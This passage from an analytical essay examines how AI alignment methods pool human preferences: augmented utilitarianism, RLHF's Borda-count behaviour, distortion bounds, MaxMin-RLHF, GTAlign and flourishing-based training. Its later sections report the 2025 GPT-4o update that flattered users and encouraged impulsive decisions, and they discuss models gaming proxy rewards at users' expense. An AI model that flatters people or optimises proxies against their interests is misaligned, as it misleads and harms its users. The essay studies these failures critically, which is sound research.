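Equation 3 has no limit on how strongly one person can feel. Suppose 1,000 people spend ten minutes in a simulation of a new railway and feel +0.5 on average, for a total of 5,000. One more person, who is terrified of trains, feels −600 over the same ten minutes and contributes −6,000. This one evaluator lowers the score of the future with the railway to −1,000. This is the utility monster problem again, except that the monster is an evaluator whom the railway needn't affect. A scale from −5 to +5 would limit that person's contribution to −50.

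The score also depends on how long the simulation lasts. Twenty minutes at +1 produces a higher score than five minutes at +3, so the designers would have to make all simulations equally long, however much time the events would take. And a pleasant simulation doesn't necessarily show a good future. A society that faces its past crimes may be less pleasant to watch than one that has forgotten them. Aliman and Kester treat these feelings as only one possible part of future wellbeing, so they could accept this point, but the equation needs something besides these feelings to correct the score.

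Simulation does help Jones in the transmitter room. Interrupting the broadcast would barely affect each viewer's feelings, but watching a man suffer electric shocks would surely make them feel much worse. If the simulation shows him, a larger audience strengthens the case for freeing him, because every viewer's distress is added to the sum. Ordinary wellbeing scores don't include this distress, since most viewers never learn about Jones.

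But this depends on what the simulation shows. If it shows the evening as the viewers would experience it at home, Jones never appears, and they feel only the annoyance of the interruption. Whoever makes the simulation can therefore decide what happens to him. Cruelty also counts in the same way as sympathy, as it does in Hibbard's design.

### The claimed escape from Arrhenius's theorem

Eckersley bases his case against utility functions on impossibility theorems. He thinks these theorems apply equally to measures that officials already use, such as the QALY. In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they rule out utility functions for AI.

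They argue that Arrhenius's theorem doesn't apply to rankings that take the evaluator's mental state into account. In their example, population A has about 10 billion very happy people and population Z has about 10,000 billion whose lives are barely acceptable. We find it repugnant to prefer Z. But if the present population, Z₀, were already like Z, its members might find it repugnant to prefer A, because 999 out of every 1,000 people would have to disappear, which could mean that their population died out or fell victim to genocide.

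Aliman and Kester are right that the theorem, as stated, doesn't cover their ranking. It covers rankings that depend only on people's wellbeing, and theirs also depends on where we start, how we get to the result and who is judging. People plausibly judge this way, since the participants surveyed by Caviola and colleagues were much more demanding when they had to press a button to create the world.

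The example is less convincing, because Parfit's conclusion compares populations when other things are equal, and they are not equal if one population is reached through genocide. A total utilitarian would also object to killing nearly everyone in Z₀, even without considering how the evaluators feel.

The theorem also applies once we hold the other factors fixed. Suppose Lena is the only evaluator, and an AI is about to settle an empty planet. It could create any of the populations in Arrhenius's proof there, by the same harmless method and with no effect on anyone else. Lena knows only how well off the settlers would be, and her own state doesn't change while she decides. (Aliman and Kester also make this last assumption, to keep their first equation simple.) The numbers she assigns to the populations can then differ only because the settlers' wellbeing differs, and those numbers put all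 the populations in a single order. The theorem covers rankings of this kind, so hers must violate at least one of the six requirements. The same is true if we replace Lena with a fixed group of people and add up their numbers.

Aliman and Kester could reply that a violation doesn't matter, because their function only describes what the evaluators feel. This reply is consistent, but a total utilitarian who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion also avoids the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. And Arrhenius chose weak, intuitively appealing requirements, so many people are likely to object to whichever one Lena's feelings violate.

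Including the action isn't enough to avoid the theorem either. Aliman and Kester note that the theorem also affects deontological ethics, which judges actions by whether they follow moral rules. So any way of avoiding it must include the evaluator.

Making the judgment depend on the evaluator creates a problem, however, because people in A and people in Z₀ both prefer to stay as they are. If an AI gradually turned A into Z₀, the evaluators would oppose the change at the start and oppose reversing it by the end. Augmented utilitarianism has no further standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. Aliman and Kester want society to update the function regularly, much as democracies hold elections, but the AI would already have shaped the new evaluators, as with Hibbard's updates.

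In *Persons and value*, Beard (2015) also argues that levels of welfare often don't determine how populations rank, and that the impossibility results come from ignoring other facts that matter. But Beard uses those facts to build a theory of which populations are better, while Aliman and Kester's function represents only which ones certain people prefer at a certain time.

### People who cannot take part

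Future people, babies, animals and people with severe dementia can't assign weights or sit through a simulation, so they matter in equations 2 and 3 only as far as the participants care about them. Aliman and Kester criticised the utilitarian's function for counting future people's wellbeing but not how we feel about it, but their equation 3 makes the opposite mistake of counting only how we feel.

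Our feelings are a poor substitute because they barely respond to numbers, as the study of what people would pay to save birds suggests. If people find a simulated disaster with a million victims about as upsetting as one with a billion, an AI guided by equation 3 has little reason to prefer the smaller disaster. The same insensitivity helps to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since people watching a vast number of barely good lives wouldn't feel a vast amount of pleasure.

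Aliman and Kester suggest that a representative group of experts, rather than the whole society, could write the function. The experts could include future generations, but they would have to guess what those people would want, and no one from those generations could correct them.

### The later version

The two 2019 papers that set out the framework contain no experiments, and *Requisite Variety* leaves the first ones to future work. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) doesn't report any either. A simple experiment would show people the same final population reached by different routes and measure how much their ratings changed. Researchers could also repeat the test with the same people on another day to find out how much the ratings depend on mood.

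By 2022, Aliman and Kester described the framework as a scaffold "left blank", which users or a society can fill with their own values concerning the evaluator, the agent, the action and the person affected. Wellbeing is no longer necessarily the goal. They still claim that their functions avoid the impossibility theorems, now because the functions cover all four elements and add up over time. But adding up over time produces a single number for each option, so Lena's ranking of settlers would still face the same problem.

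Aliman and Kester also object to part of Eckersley's solution. If an AI is uncertain which moral view is right, they think it should ask a human rather than choose at random, because people can come up with new options. This is sensible when there is time to ask, but they admit that a fast system might do damage before anyone has understood its message. They suggest giving the system live information about people's bodies, such as their level of physiological arousal, though they warn that this would create privacy and security risks.

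A scaffold with no built-in values can't protect a minority by itself, because a hostile majority could fill it with its own values. Aliman and Kester would ideally have the law limit which values people may put into AI systems used in public.

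## AI systems trained on pooled human ratings

Nobody has built Hibbard's AI or the one that Aliman and Kester describe, but companies already train chatbots on the pooled judgements of many people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number, called its reward, so that the numbers fit the raters' choices as well as possible.
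3. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high reward, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers X to Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_X − r_Y))),

where r_X and r_Y are the rewards of the two answers. If X's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose X 73 per cent of the time. The reward model doesn't know who made which choice, so it can't tell a divided population from one person who keeps changing her mind. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a "mythical user" whose tastes fit everyone's choices best.

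This reward measures which outputs people prefer, not their psychological wellbeing. Raters judge a text soon after reading it, not how their lives go afterwards. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing and no reward marks a neutral level. Raters often aren't saying what they want for themselves, either. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that raters apply criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which belong to the role of an assistant. Ratings made this way are a poor guide to the raters' happiness, just as an examiner's marks are a poor guide to how happy the essays made her.

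### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose the ratings did reflect wellbeing. Answer X gives 70 people 1 unit more wellbeing than answer Y does, and gives 30 people 5 units less. X adds 70 units and takes away 150, so Y is better by 80. But if each person votes for the answer that is better for them, X wins 70 to 30. The reward model then gives X a reward 0.85 higher than Y's (the natural logarithm of 70/30), and training shifts the chatbot toward X. The rewards would be the same if the 30 people each lost 500 units, or a hundredth of a unit.

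So counting choices can sacrifice a minority even when doing so lowers total wellbeing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

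Real raters sometimes pick the answer that is worse for them, probably more often when they care less, so their mistakes carry some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gain or loss from X replacing the difference in rewards. The 70 who gain from X then choose it 73 per cent of the time and the 30 who lose choose it less than 1 per cent of the time, so X still wins, but with only 51 per cent of the votes. If everyone were a tenth as sensitive to their gain or loss, the 70 would choose X 52 per cent of the time and the 30 would choose it 38 per cent of the time, and Y would win with 52 per cent of the votes. More careful raters can therefore produce a less utilitarian chatbot.

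### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

RLHF works like a simple majority vote when there are only two possible answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more answers, if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

Suppose the data also contains two poor answers. Everyone ranks them below Y, but the 30 rank them above X, while the 70 rank X first. X wins 70 per cent of the votes against each of the other three answers, so its score is 70. Y wins 30 per cent against X and 100 per cent against each poor answer, so its score is about 77. Y now has the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

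In this case the extra answers help the minority, because ranking X below even poor answers is a sign that they strongly dislike it. But this help depends on which answers happen to be in the data, and the majority can undo it by lying. If the 70 claim to prefer both poor answers to Y, Y's score falls to 30 and X wins again.

The Borda count also stops a utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the count in effect replaces the wellbeing a person gets from an answer with the share of answers that are worse for that person, which is always between 0 and 1. A monster that would gain a million units from X adds no more to X's score than anyone else who likes X best. The same limit applies to the poor student who badly needs to hear about the Pell Grant. They think either result can be right, since a rule that favoured whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

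A better reward model can't fully solve this problem. If people always choose what is better for them, no method can reliably rank answers by average wellbeing from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the first example, the data would be the same whether the 30 lost 5 units or 500. Bond and Lang raised a similar objection to happiness scales, although a survey answer at least places a person somewhere on a scale, while a comparison only ranks the answers.

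Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some choices were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, and was almost as accurate about helpfulness (66.2 against 68.2 per cent). This method is close to maximin, which makes sense for dangerous requests, but if the disagreement were between people, a hostile 1 per cent could veto almost any answer.

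### How much average wellbeing RLHF can lose

Gölz and colleagues measured the damage as distortion, the best average utility that any permitted chatbot could give people divided by the average utility that the trained chatbot gives them. Each person's utility from an answer lies between 0 and 1. People's choices again follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter β that describes how reliably they choose the answer that is better for them.

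When each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Minimum worst-case distortion | Share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Let β be 5, and suppose that one person in 100 gets a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The other 99 get nothing from A and about 0.004 from each of the others. The minority almost always votes for A. The majority have so little at stake that they vote against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between two answers splits evenly, and no method can pick out A except by luck. Yet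 A's average utility is 0.01, about two and a half times that of any other answer.

RLHF can do much worse than this minimum, because the limit on how far the chatbot may move from its original version can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while one person gets 1 from B and nothing from A or C. Almost all the comparisons in the data are against C. A wins about 0.06 per cent of these and B about 0.10 per cent, mostly because of the one person who prefers B. B therefore has the higher reward. The original chatbot almost never gives answer C, and the limit prevents it from learning to. It chooses B over A, although B benefits only one person in 1,000 and A is a hundred times better on average.

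An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback never does worse than the minimum in the table. It looks for a chatbot that would win at least half the votes against any other chatbot within the limit, rather than assigning rewards to answers. But it also chooses X in the case of the 70 and the 30.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) If the answers that raters compare come from the same distribution as the chatbot's own answers before RLHF, the trained chatbot can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The paper also finds that a mismatch between the two distributions causes only a moderate loss unless the mismatch is extreme, as in the example with C. This is a good reason not to expect exponential losses in practice. It doesn't help with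 the evenly split votes, which no method can resolve from one choice per person. A high average can also hide a badly served minority.

### Floors for the worst off

*MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, proposed applying maximin to groups of raters. The method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group does worst. Compared with ordinary RLHF, it improved win rates by more than 16 per cent on average and by over 33 per cent for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. The experiments used GPT-2 and Tulu 2 7B, both small by today's standards.

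Maximin depends on identifying the worst-off group, which Bradley–Terry rewards can't do because they have no fixed zero. Suppose the majority's rewards are 1 for X and 0 for Y, and the minority's are −5 and 0. The lowest reward is −5 under X and 0 under Y, so maximin chooses Y. Adding 6 to both of the minority's rewards fits its choices equally well, but the lowest reward becomes 1 under X and stays 0 under Y, so maximin chooses X. The designers have to decide where each group's scale starts, and that decision can determine which group the method protects.

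*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses between answers at random. Under its assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same effect on everyone as drawing a rater at random for each question and answering as that rater would. In the case of the 70 and the 30, the chatbot gives answer X 70 per cent of the time. Total welfare is then 56 units lower than if it always gave Y, compared with 80 units lower if training makes it always give X.

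Their remedy is to maximise total welfare without letting anyone fall below a set floor. Mathematically, this is the same as adding up everyone's welfare with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Setting the floor as high as possible gives maximin.

The floor can protect the wrong people, though, by putting the majority's small interest ahead of the minority's large one. If the chatbot always gives Y, each of the 70 is half a unit worse off than with a coin toss and each of the 30 is 2.5 units better off, for a total gain of 40. If nobody may do worse than with a coin toss, the chatbot has to toss the coin, and the total gain is 0. A floor of −0.2 allows it to give Y 70 per cent of the time, for a total gain of 16. With many questions, the floor should reduce the total gain less, because someone who loses on one question can gain on another.

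Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Both the utilitarian optimum and ordinary RLHF left some of these people worse off than random answers would. A floor on individual welfare kept everyone at or above that level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

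The justification for adding up utilities here is Harsanyi's theorem, so Sen's objection applies to this method too. The method estimates how much people care about something from how consistently they choose it. If Lena picks the politer answer every time and Omar picks it four times out of five, Lena counts as caring more about politeness, although she may just be choosing more carefully.

### GTAlign's "LLM welfare"

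Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, add the language model itself to the sum, or rather to the product. Their chatbot writes out a small table of payoffs for itself and the user under different responses, and picks the response with the best joint result. Training rewards it for

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the "LLM welfare".

Despite its name, L doesn't measure the functional wellbeing that the Center for AI Safety studied. It is a weighted score, and so is U:

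- User welfare is 50 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent suitable length and 30 per cent a score that penalises long reasoning.
- LLM welfare is 40 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent suitable length, 20 per cent correct formatting of the reasoning and 20 per cent the quality of the payoff table.

Zhu and colleagues multiply the scores because adding them would let one side's gain make up for any loss to the other. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but W is 0.3 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. If either score is 0, W is 0. Maximising W is the same as maximising ln U + ln L, which is the logarithmic version of Group Prioritarianism with the user and the model as the two groups.

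This kind of fairness makes sense between two beings who can each be badly off. When one side is only a score for formatting, fairness can harm the user without benefiting anyone. Suppose U is 0.9 and L is 0.4, so W is 0.6. Lowering U to 0.8 and raising L to 0.5 increases W to 0.63. The user is worse off, and the only gain might be a tidier payoff table. The model's payoffs can also represent the company's interests. When users pay a flat subscription, the provider saves money on short answers, and Zhu and colleagues show how it can steer the chatbot by editing the payoffs.

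In their tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the method raised W by 7.2 per cent over the baselines on four familiar datasets and by 10.5 per cent on three new ones. Users' own satisfaction ratings rose by 11.3 per cent, which is better evidence that people benefited, because W is what the training rewarded. But the formula covers only one user at a time. If designers multiplied the scores of a million users, a single score of 0 would make the product 0, whatever the others scored.

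### A chatbot that flattered everyone

All these remedies try to combine people's preferences more fairly, but they can't help when a preference is itself a poor guide to wellbeing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

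In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It tentatively concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the problem worse. Before the launch, OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the launch. It later acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

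OpenAI didn't claim that the ratings alone caused this, and we can't tell from its account how much they contributed. But the case is a problem for any rule that combines ratings. If Lena, Omar and Ruth all give flattery a thumbs-up, the sum, the Borda count and maximin all favour it, even if it is bad for all three people.

One reason is that people rate an answer before they know what will come of it. Suppose a chatbot assures Omar that a cheap laptop can run the software he needs for work. He gives the answer a thumbs-up, buys the laptop, and then finds that it can't run the software. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards. In its experiments, models trained on this hindsight feedback served users' underlying interests better than models trained on feedback without hindsight. Like Hibbard's design, this method depends on how accurate the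 simulation is. Hindsight ratings can also mislead, because someone whom a chatbot has flattered for a year may look back on that year with pleasure.

### Chatbot use and loneliness

A more direct approach is to measure how people are doing after weeks of using a chatbot. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a four-week experiment, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined a way of interacting (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or any topic they liked). The participants sent more than 300,000 messages and answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people,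 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This held for every kind of voice and conversation. The kind of voice or conversation people were assigned had smaller and less consistent effects. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

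The experiment randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have used it more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the results don't show whether using one makes people lonelier. Still, they show why a company shouldn't treat heavy use as a sign that its users are doing well.

Loneliness scores would be a risky reward for the same reason as Bhutan's average. A chatbot could lower its users' average loneliness by driving lonely people away, unless the company also tracked the people who stopped using it.

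### Training for flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to aim for human flourishing as well as safety. They argue that RLHF optimises for people's preferences, which often differ from their wellbeing, because people may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding.

They note that existing flourishing benchmarks mostly score a model's answers to single questions, which is weak evidence of its effect on people. They would rather follow users over time and measure changes in mood, loneliness, independence, skill and resilience. Since this is slow, they also suggest using short-term signs that might predict the long-term results, such as whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. A tutoring chatbot would score well if the student finished the task and could later do it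 alone. These measures would have caught some of what thumbs-up ratings missed. But each is still a proxy, and a model trained to make people feel competent could do so by praising them.

Developers also have to decide when a chatbot may resist what its user wants. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about paternalism and would let users choose. One user could ask for a chatbot that holds her to her long-term goals, and another could ask for one that just follows instructions. This respects people's own view of a good life, but it gives little protection to a user who likes flattery and chooses a chatbot that provides it.

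They reject adding up everyone's wellbeing. In their view, flourishing has too many parts, and people disagree about them too much, for a single reward to capture it. They also don't want to merge different populations into one average preference. Communities would instead adapt shared models to their own values, perhaps by buying a ready-made package from an organisation they trust, and could leave if they disagreed with the result. (One entry in their table of possible evaluations nevertheless suggests Hendrycks's connection-weighted sum of wellbeing.)

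For many uses of chatbots, giving each group the answer that is better for them is much better than any way of pooling the votes. If the 70 get X and the 30 get Y, the total is 70 units higher than if everyone got Y, and nobody is worse off. This would also solve the problem in the Pell Grant case, as long as the chatbot knew which students needed the information.

Letting people choose only works when one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. A hospital that uses an AI to decide who gets a kidney can't give each patient a model that puts that patient first. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that helping rich, well-connected populations flourish can come at the expense of poor ones, and call for fairness between the two. They suggest public deliberation and new forms of arbitration between AI systems with different values. In one example they describe, about 1,000 representative participants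 helped write principles for a language model, and the resulting model was less biased without doing worse on benchmarks. But they give no rule for how much one group may lose so that another can gain. Any assembly or arbitrator would still have to compare some people's losses with others' gains.
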